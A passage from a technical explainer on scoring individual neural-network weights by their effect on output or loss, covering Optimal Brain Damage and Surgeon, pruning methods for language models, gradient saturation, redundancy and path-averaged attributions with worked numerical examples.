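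Suppose a network has one weight, w, and its output is f = w. The desired output is 2, and the loss is 0.5 (w − 2)². Training brings w to 2, where the loss gradient, w − 2, is 0. The first-order estimate of the effect of removing w is therefore 0, even though setting w to 0 raises the loss from 0 to 2. A score based on the gradient of the output still works. The derivative of f is 1, so the score is 1 × 2 = 2, which is exactly how far f falls when w is removed.

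The average gradient can also be zero because the gradients of different examples cancel. If half the examples have a desired output of 1 and half have 3, the average loss is again lowest at w = 2. The gradient there is +1 for each example with a desired output of 1 and −1 for each example with a desired output of 3. A first-order score for the loss on one example can therefore be informative even when the score for the average loss is zero.

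### How close training comes to a zero gradient

In practice, training often stops before the loss reaches a minimum. *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* (Laurent, Ballas and colleagues, 2020) gives early stopping as one reason. This common practice ends training before the network fits its training examples too closely, so the gradient may not be near zero and needs to be checked in each network.

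Weight decay, a common addition to training, also keeps the loss gradient away from zero. It adds a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights, where λ is a small constant. At a minimum of the loss plus the penalty, the two gradients cancel, so the gradient of the loss alone is −λw. The first-order estimate of how much the loss rises when a weight w is removed is then λw², so ranking weights by this estimate is the same as ranking them by size.

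Weights that feed a normalisation step cannot reach even this balance. Their scores w g add up to zero, whereas the balance would require them to add up to −λ times the sum of the squared weights. *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022) proves that, with weight decay, the training objective therefore has no stationary point while such a group of weights is non-zero.

### Changing the error function

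Mozer and Smolensky had already encountered the vanishing gradient in *Skeletonization* (presented in 1988). They defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. Measuring this directly takes a pass through the training data for every unit, so they instead multiplied each unit's activation by a coefficient α, which is 1 in the ordinary network and 0 when the unit is absent. The first-order estimate of relevance is the negative of the derivative of the error with respect to α, evaluated at α = 1.

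They trained their networks on squared error but computed the scores from the absolute error |t − o|, where t is the desired output and o the actual one. The derivative of squared error with respect to o shrinks as o approaches t, while the derivative of absolute error stays at 1 or −1 until the two are equal. With a single output unit, the new score for one example therefore equals the first-order score of the output itself, up to sign.

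Their test used a network with four on/off inputs, A to D. The output should be on when A and B are both on and, as an exception, when all four inputs are off. After training, one hidden unit handled the rule, which by Mozer and Smolensky's count covers 15 of the 16 input patterns, and the other handled the exception. Over 100 runs, the average score from absolute error was 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit. With squared error, the scores were 0.029 and 0.033, which wrongly ranked the exception unit higher. The network always learned the exception last, so that one pattern had the largest remaining error and dominated the gradient.

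The estimates were more accurate for ranking relevance than for measuring its size. In another task, one input alone determined the answer and the others were only correlated with it. Its estimated relevance was 0.46 and the others' were 0.03 or less in absolute value, but its measured relevance was 5.36.

### Summing gradients over training

In 1990, Karnin proposed using the gradients from during training, before they vanish. *Multilayer Feed-Forward Artificial Neural Network Integrated with Sensitivity Based Connection Pruning Method* (Urolagin, Prema and colleagues, 2012) gives the derivation. Let w₀ be a weight's initial value and w its final value.

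1. The cost of removing the weight equals w multiplied by the average slope of the error between 0 and w, with the sign reversed.
2. Training visits only the values between w₀ and w. Since w₀ is usually small, the average slope over that range can stand in for the slope from 0.
3. All the weights change during training, so the total fall in error is not the work of one weight. Adding up the derivative times the change in this weight at every training step isolates its share.

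The estimate is therefore

S = −(sum over steps of g Δw) · w / (w − w₀)

In the one-weight example, training the weight in small steps from 0.1 to 2 gives a sum of −1.805 and an estimate of 1.9, close to the true value of 2. The estimate would be exact if training had started from zero.

The method adds almost no computation during training, but it needs a record of the whole run, so it can't score a finished model without one. It also uses gradients computed when the other weights had different values. The formula fails when a weight ends at its starting value, since w − w₀ is then zero.

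Urolagin and colleagues applied it to a small network for handwritten digits. Removing 82 low-scoring connections after 1,000 passes through the data left training accuracy at 96.83%. Removing another 56 after 4,000 passes lowered it to 88.71%, although more training restored it. Low scores evidently did not guarantee that a group of weights was safe to remove.

### Optimal Brain Damage

Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, published in the proceedings of a 1989 conference, took a route that works on a finished network. They kept the training loss as the target and added the next term of its Taylor series. Let g_i be the gradient of the average loss L for weight i, and h_ij its second derivative with respect to weights i and j. If each weight changes by δ_i, then

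change in L = Σ g_i δ_i + ½ Σ h_ii δ_i² + ½ Σ h_ij δ_i δ_j + higher-order terms

where the third sum runs over pairs with i ≠ j. The second derivatives form a table called the Hessian, H. For a network with 2,600 parameters it already has more than 6.5 million entries, so Le Cun and colleagues made three assumptions.

- The "extremal" assumption is that training has converged to a minimum. Every g_i is then zero and the first sum disappears.
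- The "diagonal" assumption is that the cost of deleting several weights is the sum of the costs of deleting each one. This removes the terms for pairs.
- The "quadratic" assumption is that the loss is close enough to a quadratic function for the higher-order terms to be negligible.

Removing weight i means setting δ_i to −w_i, which leaves a score of

s_i = ½ h_ii w_i²

In the one-weight example, the second derivative is 1 everywhere, so the score is ½ · 1 · 2² = 2. This equals the true increase in loss because the loss is quadratic. The diagonal assumption matters when someone adds the scores of several weights, but not when only one weight is removed, since every term for a pair is then zero.

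A modified backward pass computes all the diagonal second derivatives with about as much computation as a gradient takes. For an ordinary weight on one example, h_ii is the square of the activation entering the weight, multiplied by the second derivative of the loss with respect to the total input of the unit the weight feeds.

Le Cun and colleagues tested the score on a network with 2,578 free parameters, which they trained on about 9,300 examples to read handwritten digits from postal codes. Deleting weights in order of score raised the loss significantly less than deleting the smallest weights first. Deleting weights at random raised the loss so much that the curve did not fit on the same graph. The sum of the scores predicted the actual rise in loss well for up to about 800 deletions, or 30% of the parameters. After that, the neglected terms for pairs and the higher-order terms became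 too large. With retraining, they deleted about 1,500 parameters, or 60%, and performance stayed almost the same on training and test data.

The retrained figure doesn't measure the accuracy of the scores, because retraining repairs damage that the scores may have failed to predict. The comparison without retraining is the relevant one for attribution, and it supports the sum of the scores only for the first 30%.

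They also used the scores to redesign an older network with 10,000 parameters, removing its second-to-last layer and halving the number of parameters. The squared error rose tenfold on the training set and by 50% on the test set, yet the network misclassified fewer test digits. A weight's effect on the loss can therefore differ from its effect on the network's answers.

Reed and Marks (1999), in the textbook *Neural Smithing*, compared each weight's score with the rise in error from removing that weight alone. In a small network trained to reproduce its input, low scores predicted the rise reasonably well. They predicted it less well after some weights had been removed, even when the network was retrained and the scores were recomputed. Removing some low-scoring weights then raised the error more than removing higher-scoring ones.

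### Optimal Brain Surgeon

Adjusting a network's remaining weights can often repair part of the damage from removing one. Hassibi and Stork's *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (1992) built this repair into the score. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, still assumes a minimum and a quadratic loss but keeps the whole Hessian. It finds the weight changes δ that minimise the predicted rise in loss, ½ δᵀHδ, subject to weight q changing by −w_q, which sets it to zero.

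1. A Lagrange multiplier μ handles the condition. Setting the derivative of ½ δᵀHδ + μ(δ_q + w_q) to zero gives Hδ = −μ e_q, where e_q is a vector with 1 in position q and 0 elsewhere.
2. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian gives δ = −μ H⁻¹ e_q.
3. The condition δ_q = −w_q then fixes μ = w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq, where [H⁻¹]_qq is the q-th diagonal entry of the inverse.
4. Substituting δ into ½ δᵀHδ gives the score:

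L_q = w_q² / (2 [H⁻¹]_qq)

If two weights both equal 1 and multiply closely correlated inputs, H might be [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]]. Optimal Brain Damage then gives each weight a score of ½ · 1 · 1² = 0.5. The diagonal entries of H⁻¹ are 1/0.19, or about 5.26, so Optimal Brain Surgeon gives each weight a score of about 0.095. Its score is lower because it removes one weight and raises the other from 1 to 1.9, which offsets most of the increase in loss.

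Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. Removing a weight and leaving everything else unchanged raises the loss by 0.5, while removing it and letting the other weight adjust raises the loss by 0.095. When H has only positive curvature, the increase with adjustment can never be larger than the increase without it, since making no adjustment is always an option.

For attribution, the increase in loss from deleting a weight without adjusting the others is usually more relevant, because it describes the network as it is. Optimal Brain Surgeon instead scores a weight by the increase that remains after the other weights are adjusted to compensate. If two weights do the same job on identical inputs, it gives each a score of zero, because the network could work without either one if the other were adjusted, even though the trained network uses both.

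The increase in loss after compensation also depends on the order in which weights are removed. In the example, removing the first weight raises the loss by 0.095 and leaves the second weight at 1.9. Removing the second then raises the loss by ½ · 1.9² = 1.805. If the second weight is removed first, the two increases are swapped. A weight's score in a pruning run therefore depends partly on when the method reached it.

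Hassibi and Stork report that the Hessian was far from diagonal in every problem they studied, and argue that Optimal Brain Damage often deletes the wrong weights as a result. Their clearest evidence is a network with nine weights that computes XOR, a function that is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Deletion by size, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon each removed a different weight in the main example. Only the network pruned by Optimal Brain Surgeon could still compute XOR, and retraining did not fix the other two. From other starting points, the other two methods sometimes removed a correct weight, and Optimal Brain Surgeon always did.

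On the MONK's problems, three standard logic problems, Optimal Brain Surgeon cut networks from 58, 39 and 39 weights to 14, 15 and 4 with no loss of accuracy. With some retraining along the way, it also cut a version of NETtalk, a network that converts English text into speech sounds, from 5,546 weights to 1,560 and lowered the test error from 5,259 to 4,701. These larger tests did not include a comparison with Optimal Brain Damage, but a follow-up by Hassibi, Stork and colleagues did. After training that stopped at the lowest validation error, pruning with Optimal Brain Surgeon lowered the test error further, but pruning with Optimal Brain Damage did not.

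### Building the Hessian from gradients

Hassibi and Stork made the full Hessian affordable for small networks by dropping part of it. For squared error, each second derivative of the loss has one part made of products of output gradients and another part multiplied by the remaining error, t − o. Near a good fit the remaining error is small, so they kept only the products. With one output f and a loss of ½ (t − f)², this leaves

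h_ij ≈ average over examples of (∂f/∂w_i)(∂f/∂w_j)

The matrix is a sum with one simple term per example, so its inverse can be computed in a single pass through the data, with one update per example. The sum starts from a small multiple of the identity matrix, which keeps it invertible even when the terms from the data alone would not.

Putting this approximation into the Optimal Brain Damage score gives

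½ h_ii w_i² ≈ ½ · average of (w_i ∂f/∂w_i)²

The expression in brackets is the first-order removal score for the output, so the second-order score for the loss is half the mean square of the first-order scores for the output. Squaring keeps examples from cancelling each other out, and using f in place of the loss keeps the score from shrinking as the fit improves. Laurent and colleagues note that practical versions of Optimal Brain Damage use this kind of approximation rather than the true Hessian. The score is still zero if the output's derivative is zero on every example.

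### Second-order scores in language models

A model with a billion weights has a Hessian with 10^18 entries. Recent pruning methods for language models avoid using the full matrix in two main ways, and each changes what the score means.

One way to keep the Hessian small is to prune each layer separately and aim to preserve that layer's output instead of the training loss. The error is then the squared difference between the layer's original and pruned outputs on sample text. *OBS-Diff* (2025), which adapts the approach to image generators, gives the Hessian of this error as 2XXᵀ, where the columns of X are the layer's inputs. Every row of the weight matrix has the same Hessian, and weights in different rows do not interact, so a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs needs a table of about 17 million entries instead of 280 trillion.

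This error is exactly quadratic in the layer's weights, and its gradient is exactly zero before pruning, so the assumptions that were doubtful for the training loss hold by construction. However, the score measures a weight's effect on its own layer's output, which later layers may remove or amplify. *MOONSHOT* (2026) describes the layer's error as a local approximation of the training loss. It prunes with an objective that combines this error and a second-order approximation of the loss itself.

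The layer-by-layer approach still has to update the inverse Hessian after every deletion. Optimal Brain Compression, a method from 2022, does this with a short formula, reproduced in *Spiking Brain Compression* (2025), instead of computing a new inverse each time. SparseGPT, a widely used method from 2023, processes the columns of the weight matrix in a fixed order so that all rows can share the same inverse information. The order matters because the method can compensate for weights removed from a column only by adjusting columns it has not yet processed. *ROSE* (2026) explains that SparseGPT works from left to right, and proposes a reordering to improve accuracy.

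Other work changes what is removed. *Thanos* (2025) prunes language models in blocks, and *S³* (2026) extends both classic scores to blocks of weights. If the two weights in the earlier example form one block, the block version of Optimal Brain Damage gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, while that of Optimal Brain Surgeon gives 1.9, the true increase in loss from removing both. *SVD-Surgeon* (2026) applies Optimal Brain Surgeon to singular values, the strengths of the simple patterns that add up to a weight matrix.

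The other way to avoid the full Hessian is to keep the training loss and replace each diagonal entry with the average squared gradient of the loss, an approximation called the empirical Fisher. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) uses it to prune language models, on the grounds that estimating the Hessian would take too much computation. The average squared gradient can be large even when the average gradient is zero, because squaring stops the gradients of different examples from cancelling.

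The replacement can still be badly wrong. If half the desired outputs for the one-weight network at w = 2 are 2 − s and half are 2 + s, removing the weight raises the average loss by 2 for any s. The individual gradients are s and −s, so the average squared gradient is s² and the estimated increase is ½ · s² · 2² = 2s². This estimate is exact when s = 1 but only 0.02 when s = 0.1. When the network fits every example perfectly, the estimate is zero, so it fails in the same way as the first-order score it was meant to replace.

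Both *Hidden in Plain Sight* and *SVD-Surgeon* also assume that a pretrained model's loss gradient is negligible. This assumption is worth checking before dropping the first-order term, because training may have stopped before reaching a minimum.

### Where the quadratic approximation fails

According to the survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), the second-order methods require an invertible Hessian, a small change to the weights, and a Hessian that stays constant throughout that change. Removing weights often violates the last two conditions, especially when many are removed at once.

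Scores for single weights can also give a wrong estimate of a group's effect, even if the loss is perfectly quadratic. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), which prunes language models to study their tendency to agree with users, notes that weights with small separate scores can have a large joint effect, and that high-scoring weights can be partly redundant. In the two-weight example, the separate loss increases add up to 1, but the joint increase is 1.9. If the off-diagonal entries were −0.9 instead of 0.9, the joint increase would be only 0.1. The paper also notes that pruning only a small fraction of a model's weights does not make these joint terms small.

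Including the off-diagonal terms does not always help, because weights on the same path multiply each other. Let f = a c with a = c = 1 and a desired output of 1, so the loss is 0.5 (a c − 1)². Every entry of the Hessian is 1. Removing either weight alone raises the loss by 0.5, which matches its diagonal score. Removing both also raises the loss by 0.5, but the diagonal scores add up to 1 and the full quadratic formula gives 2.

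Pruning in small rounds and recomputing the scores each time reduces such errors. Laurent and colleagues tested this on three image networks, one with 9.7 million parameters, using up to 140 rounds without retraining in between. Pruning raised the loss far less when they used more rounds. But the first round moves a network away from the minimum of its loss, so the gradient is no longer zero, and scores that included the gradient could beat Optimal Brain Damage.

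In the two-weight example, once one weight is removed, the other stays at 1 and has a gradient of −0.9. Removing it too would raise the loss by 1.4. The first-order term accounts for 0.9 of this increase and the second-order term for 0.5, so Optimal Brain Damage, which keeps only the second-order term, misses most of it. Laurent and colleagues found that the first-order score alone preserved the loss about as well as the version with both terms, with less computation. They also found that preserving the loss better did not necessarily produce a better network after retraining.

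Cross-entropy causes a different failure. Suppose the logit for the correct answer is a single weight w = 6 and the only other logit is 0. The network gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9975, and the loss is about 0.0025. The first and second derivatives of the loss are also about 0.0025 in size. To estimate how much removing w would raise the loss, the first-order term gives 0.015 and the second-order term adds 0.044, for a total of 0.059. Setting w to zero raises the loss by 0.69, nearly twelve times as much, because the probability drops to one half. The first-order score for the logit is 6, which is exactly how much the logit falls when w is removed.

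## Output gradients that are zero for weights that matter

Differentiating the output instead of the loss avoids the zero gradient that training produces. But the derivative of the output can also be zero, or nearly zero, for a weight that the output depends on. This can happen when the weight acts through a function that is flat at the weight's current value, or when a second weight can replace it, so removing either one alone has no effect.

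### Saturation

The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), rises from 0 to 1 and is almost flat at both ends. When z is the difference between two logits, σ(z) is the softmax probability of the first of two answers. Let p = σ(w x) with x = 1. The derivative of p with respect to w is p(1 − p), so the removal score is w p(1 − p). Removing w changes p to 0.5.

| w | p | Removal score w g | Actual fall in p |
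|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 0.231 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.210 | 0.381 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.033 | 0.493 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00045 | 0.49995 |

At w = 10, the score is about 1,100 times too small. The score peaks when w is about 1.5 and then falls, even though the actual effect keeps growing. A weight of 0.01 has a score of 0.0025, so ranking by score would put it above a weight of 10. Adding the second-order term of the Taylor series only raises the estimate at w = 10 to 0.0027, because the second derivative is tiny there too.

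### Inactive units

A weight's derivative can be zero because a ReLU unit is off, even though replacing the weight would switch the unit on, as with b in the four-weight network. The removal score fails in the same way when a weight keeps a unit off. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(u x₁ + v x₂) with both inputs equal to 1, u = 2 and v = −3. Its total input is −1, so it outputs 0 and its derivatives with respect to u and v are both 0. Removing v turns the unit on and raises its output to 2. A negative bias can also keep a unit off in this way.

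A smooth activation function replaces the zero gradient with a small number, which can have the wrong sign. If the unit uses GELU, its output is −0.16 and the derivative with respect to v is −0.083. The first-order estimate is that removing v lowers the output by 0.25, but the output rises by 2.11.

A score computed over many inputs is less likely to be zero for a weight that matters, because a unit that is off for one input may be on for another. The score stays at zero only if the unit is off for every input in the test.

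### Slopes that multiply through layers

The chain rule multiplies the slopes of successive layers, so slopes below 1 can make the derivative for an early weight tiny. This tiny derivative is sometimes correct. For example, if every layer divides its input by ten, the output barely depends on the first weight.

The derivative is misleading when each layer acts as a switch. Suppose each unit computes σ(10(z − 0.5)), which is close to 1 for inputs near 1 and close to 0 for inputs near 0. The first unit receives w x, with w = x = 1, and each later unit receives the previous unit's output. After five units the output is 0.993, and removing w lowers it to 0.007. But the slope at each unit is only about 0.07, so the removal score is about 0.0000017. With ten units the score is about 3 × 10⁻¹², which rounds to zero in 16-bit half precision, although removing w has the same effect as before.

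Depth alone does not cause this failure. In a ReLU network without biases, each layer's removal scores add up to the output, however many layers the network has. In a transformer, the gradient can also reach early layers through the running sum, bypassing the later blocks.

### Saturated attention

Attention weights come from a softmax, so they saturate as well. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) studies the consequences in Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. It scores activations, not weights. Given two prompts, such as one that names Barcelona and its country and one that names Beijing and its country, the score estimates how much the loss on the first prompt would change if one activation took its value from the second. Measuring this exactly takes one run per activation. Attribution patching instead applies the first-order replacement score to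 activations, with the derivatives taken on the first prompt, so one backward pass covers every activation.

In the 12-billion-parameter model, many of the activations that this estimate wrongly ranked low were queries and keys. Replacing them often changed an attention weight greatly, as expected if saturation were the cause.

Their correction computes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after it. Suppose a head adds 5α to a logit, where α = σ(s) is the attention weight on one token, and replacing a query lowers s from 8 to −2. The slope of the sigmoid at 8 is about 0.0003, so the plain gradient estimate is a fall of 0.017 in the logit. The correction recomputes α, which falls from 0.9997 to 0.119, and multiplies this change by 5, the derivative of the logit with respect to α, to get the true fall of 4.4. For all queries and keys together, the correction takes less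 compute than two forward passes.

The same correction would work for query and key weights, but it would take more computation, because removing each weight produces a different attention pattern. A head that turns 4,096 incoming activations into a query of 128 numbers has 524,288 query weights. Removing or replacing the whole query matrix at once requires only one new pattern.

Kramár and colleagues found a different failure, which occurs when an activation's direct effect on the answer nearly cancels its indirect effect through later layers. If the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is 1. Estimating the indirect effect as −9.9 is a 10% error, but it shrinks the estimated total to 0.1. To break up the cancellation, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. This takes one backward pass per layer.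 The benefit is smaller for averages over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't on another.

The method with both corrections is called AtP\*. It missed fewer important activations than plain attribution patching, which already outperformed the other fast methods tested. The evaluation measured how well the method ranked activations, not how accurate the sizes of its estimates were. The evaluation also has limited relevance to weights, because Kramár and colleagues score each neuron after its activation function, where the network's output is closer to linear in the neuron's value. A neuron's incoming weights act before the activation function, so the gradients used to score them must pass through it.

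Correcting one nonlinear step also leaves the errors from every later step in place. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared the curvature of a neuron's activation function with the curvature of the model's output as the neuron's input changed. Across three model families, the output's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with the activation function's curvature alone made them worse. Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from the rest of the network. This is compatible with the attention correction's success, because that correction targets the components that a first-order estimate misses almost completely.

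### Redundancy

Let f = min(1, u + v) with u = v = 1. A ReLU network can compute this function as 1 − ReLU(1 − u − v). Since u + v is 2, f is 1 and its derivatives with respect to u and v are both 0. Setting either u or v to 0 leaves f at 1, but setting both to 0 lowers f to 0.

Like the gradient, removing weights one at a time can miss weights that matter. If ten weights of 1 feed the same function, any nine of them can be removed without changing the output, and only removing all ten shows that the group matters. An exact test would have to try every combination of removals, and ten weights already have 1,024. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, reject an exact test because there are too many combinations, and use gradients as an approximation. Some later decomposition methods test a sample of the combinations instead.

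### Compensation in language models

In language models, later layers can offset the loss of an earlier one. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on prompts about facts, such as which sport a person plays. They replaced one layer's output with that layer's output on other prompts. They expected the logit of the model's answer to fall by at least the layer's direct contribution to it, since the replacement could also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less.

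In McGrath and colleagues' examples, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer after the replacement. Some feedforward layers that had been lowering the answer's logit lowered it less. The model had trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, so dropout cannot explain the effect. McGrath and colleagues call the evidence from these examples largely anecdotal.

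Later work found compensation on ordinary text and for much smaller parts of a model. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) replaced the outputs of single attention heads in several model families, including Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data. The models compensated for the loss of many heads in later layers. The compensation was usually partial, but it varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the loss.

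Part of the effect comes from normalisation. Let S be the normalising factor before the replacement and S′ the factor after it, and let d be the change in the head's direct contribution to a logit. If nothing else changes, Rushing and Nanda show that

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · d

Suppose the logit is 15, d is −0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.3 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in the normalising factor offsets more than half of the 0.5 drop. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of the compensation they measured to this mechanism.

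Setting a head's output to zero can have an especially strong effect on normalisation. For one head of Pythia-160M, doing so raised the correct token's logit when the head had been contributing positively to it. This result applies directly to parameters, because setting all of a head's output weights to zero also sets its output to zero. The experiments do not show how much the network compensates when a single weight is removed.

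The gradient already includes later layers' compensation to first order, because the backward pass runs through all of them. So a low score may accurately estimate a small total effect. The direct contribution, measured with later layers held fixed, is a better way to find what produced the answer in the intact network. Kramár and colleagues note that direct contributions take little compute but miss anything that acts only through later layers.

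### Other targets and larger changes

The simplest remedy for saturation is to use a logit as the target, which makes the removal score exact in the sigmoid example. This removes only the flatness of the final step, so it does not help with inactive units, saturated attention, or a logit that is itself min(1, u + v).

A larger change to the weight can also reveal an effect, but only if it leaves the flat region. Halving w from 10 to 5 lowers p by only 0.0066. When weights are redundant, revealing their effect requires changing several of them together. One of the methods that Kramár and colleagues tested applies the same idea to activations. It changes random groups of them, and each activation joins a group with probability q. An activation's score is the average effect of changing the groups that contain it minus the average effect of changing the groups that do not.

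For the removal of u and v, this method gives each weight a score of q, because removing one matters only when the other is also missing. As q approaches zero, both scores approach zero, the score each weight gets when it is removed alone. Kramár and colleagues treat such interactions as a source of bias, which is small when q is small, but someone looking for redundant weights wants to measure the interactions.

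### Averaging derivatives along a path

Path-averaged scores use derivatives from many points instead of one. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* introduced them for inputs under the name integrated gradients. The same derivation applies to weights.

1. Let w be the current weights and r a reference setting, such as all zeros or another checkpoint. Draw a straight line between them, w(t) = r + t(w − r), with t running from 0 to 1.
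2. By the chain rule, the slope of f along the line is the sum over all weights of (w_i − r_i) ∂f/∂w_i, with the derivatives taken at w(t).
3. Integrating this slope from t = 0 to t = 1 gives f(w) − f(r). The part of the integral that belongs to weight i is its score:

S_i = (w_i − r_i) · average of ∂f/∂w_i along the line

The scores therefore add up to f(w) − f(r). ReLU corners cause no difficulty as long as the line does not run along them.

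In the sigmoid example with a reference of 0, the score is σ(10) − σ(0) = 0.49995, which is the actual effect of removing the weight. The score always equals the actual effect when only one weight moves, but running the network once at the reference gives the same number with less computation. Averaging saves computation when many weights move together, because each backward pass gives the derivatives for all of them.

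For min(1, u + v), both weights equal t on the line from zero, so the output is min(1, 2t). The derivative for each weight is 1 until t reaches ½ and 0 afterwards, so its average is ½. Each weight therefore gets a score of ½, and the scores add up to 1, which is how much the output drops when both weights are removed.

In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over a few points, and the score depends on where those points are. For the sigmoid with w = 10, derivatives at w = 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 give a score of 0.499, while those at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 give only 0.25. Zhang and Wang add a second-order correction at each step, starting from the current value. Their method gives 0.0027 with one step and 0.45 with five. In their hardest test on language models, the multi-step method was more accurate than integrated gradients with less than a third of the computation. It still gives a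 score of zero to a weight behind an inactive ReLU if all the points lie on the flat part, since the second derivative is also zero there.

### The effect of the reference and the path

The scores are relative to the chosen reference. For b = −1 in the four-weight network, with the other weights fixed, a reference of 0 gives a score of 0, and a reference of +1 gives −4. Both are correct, because the output at b = −1 is the same as at 0 and 4 lower than at +1.

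Setting all the weights to zero is an obvious reference, but it adds nothing in a ReLU network with L layers and no biases. Multiplying all the weights by t multiplies the output by t^L and leaves every unit on the same side of its corner. Each derivative is then t^(L−1) times its current value, and the average of t^(L−1) between 0 and 1 is 1/L. The path-averaged score is therefore

S_i = w_i g_i / L

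which is the first-order removal score divided by the number of layers. The ranking stays the same, and every zero stays zero. In the unit with u = 2 and v = −3, the total input is negative along the whole line, so v still gets a score of 0 although removing it turns the unit on.

A zero reference causes a different problem for weights that feed a normalisation step. Take f = w₁ / √(w₁² + w₂² + ε) with w₁ = 3, w₂ = 4 and ε = 0.00001. Because f changes rapidly near zero, the scores for the line from zero are large, at 3.31 for w₁ and −2.71 for w₂. They add up to 0.6, as they should, but f always stays between −1 and 1, and removing w₁ alone lowers it by only 0.6. A second checkpoint is a safer reference for such weights, as long as the line to it stays away from zero.

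The scores also depend on the path. If u rises from 0 to 1 before v does, u scores 1 and v scores 0, and the opposite order swaps the scores. A straight line avoids choosing an order but gives larger weights higher scores. With u = 3 and v = 1, the scores are 0.75 and 0.25, even though either weight alone would keep min(1, u + v) at 1.

Giving some points on the line more weight in the average also changes the scores. *Matryoshka attribution* learns its scores by training, and its appendix proves that after one step of plain gradient descent they are approximately path-averaged scores with their mean subtracted. The default settings weight the derivatives by 6t(1 − t), which is largest in the middle of the line, and another setting uses 2(1 − t), which is largest at the reference end. In the sigmoid example, these weightings would change the score from 0.50 to 0.32 and 0.86 respectively,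 before the mean is subtracted.

### The impossibility theorem

Path-averaged scores depend on the function's behavior along the whole path from the reference, so they can be a poor guide to its behavior near the current value. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for input features, such as an applicant's income in a model that predicts loan defaults. The theorem covers every method with two properties.

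- A method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus the average output over a baseline. The baseline can be a single reference point or a distribution.
- A method is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a widely used method based on a feature's average effect over all orders of adding features. *Feature Attribution from First Principles (2025)* argues that the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions, so switching between such methods may not help.

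The theorem assumes that the feature can take any value in an interval around its current one, and that the baseline puts some probability outside that interval. It also assumes that, for each behaviour being compared inside the interval, the set of possible models includes ones that behave that way there and continue outside as any piecewise linear function with two pieces. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this last condition when the behaviour inside the interval is itself piecewise linear.

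Suppose someone uses only the scores to decide between two hypotheses about the interval, for example that the output rises with income or that it falls. Sensitivity and specificity are the probabilities of deciding correctly under each hypothesis, for the worst model that satisfies it. By the theorem, specificity is at most 1 − sensitivity, which is no better than guessing at random.

The proof constructs two models that behave differently inside the interval but have the same score. If the output depends on only one feature, completeness and linearity require that feature's score to equal the difference between the current output and the average output over the baseline. Changing the function outside the interval can give this difference any value without affecting the behaviour inside.

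A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often the scores mislead in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested whether the scores revealed the direction and strength of each feature's effect within 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but all the methods were close to guessing on images.

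They also prove that the plain gradient does work when the changes in question are small enough. For larger changes, they recommend evaluating the model repeatedly. In one of their examples with ten features, this method detects a relevant effect more than 90% of the time with about 20,000 evaluations, and it gives no false positives.

*The Attribution Impossibility (2026)* proves a different limit, that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof relies on different models fitting the data about equally well, so the result is less relevant to the weights of one trained network.

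### From input features to parameters

One can apply Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem to parameters by holding the input fixed and treating each weight as a feature. The definitions of completeness and linearity then carry over unchanged. The first assumption also carries over, because a weight can increase or decrease and, unless the weight is close to zero, any small interval around it excludes the zero reference.

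The assumption of a rich set of models may not hold for weights, even if it holds for input features. A network can be almost any function of its input features, but its architecture restricts how the output depends on its weights. For example, a logit in an ordinary feedforward network is linear in the last layer's weights. If only those weights change, their path-averaged scores are exact, and dividing each score by the change in its weight gives the logit's derivative with respect to that weight. Weights in earlier layers can have much more complicated effects, but whether they meet the assumption depends on the network.

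Even so, small networks can reproduce the ambiguity behind the theorem. Consider three functions of a weight w at w = 2, each of which a ReLU network can compute:

| f for w between 0 and 2 | f at w = 0 | f at w = 2 | Path-averaged score | Slope at w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, w) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| w/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2w − 3 ReLU(w − 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The score is 1 in every row, so it cannot show whether a small increase in w would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. But removing w lowers f by 1 in all three cases, which matches the score exactly. The theorem does not rule out this match, because it concerns behaviour in an interval that leaves out at least part of the baseline. A path-averaged score can therefore give the exact effect of removing one weight but be no help in predicting the effect of a small change to it.

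When several weights change together, only the sum of their scores exactly matches the change in output. In the redundancy example, removing u alone has no effect, and removing it after v lowers the output by 1. Its score is 0.5, the average of these two effects.

*Matryoshka attribution* learns an order in which to keep or replace weights, according to a loss that the user chooses. The theorem does not apply to its scores, which are neither complete nor linear, since adding the same number to all of them changes nothing in the method. The learned order may still be wrong, and checking it requires running the network with the weights changed.

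## Tests against actual removal or replacement of weights

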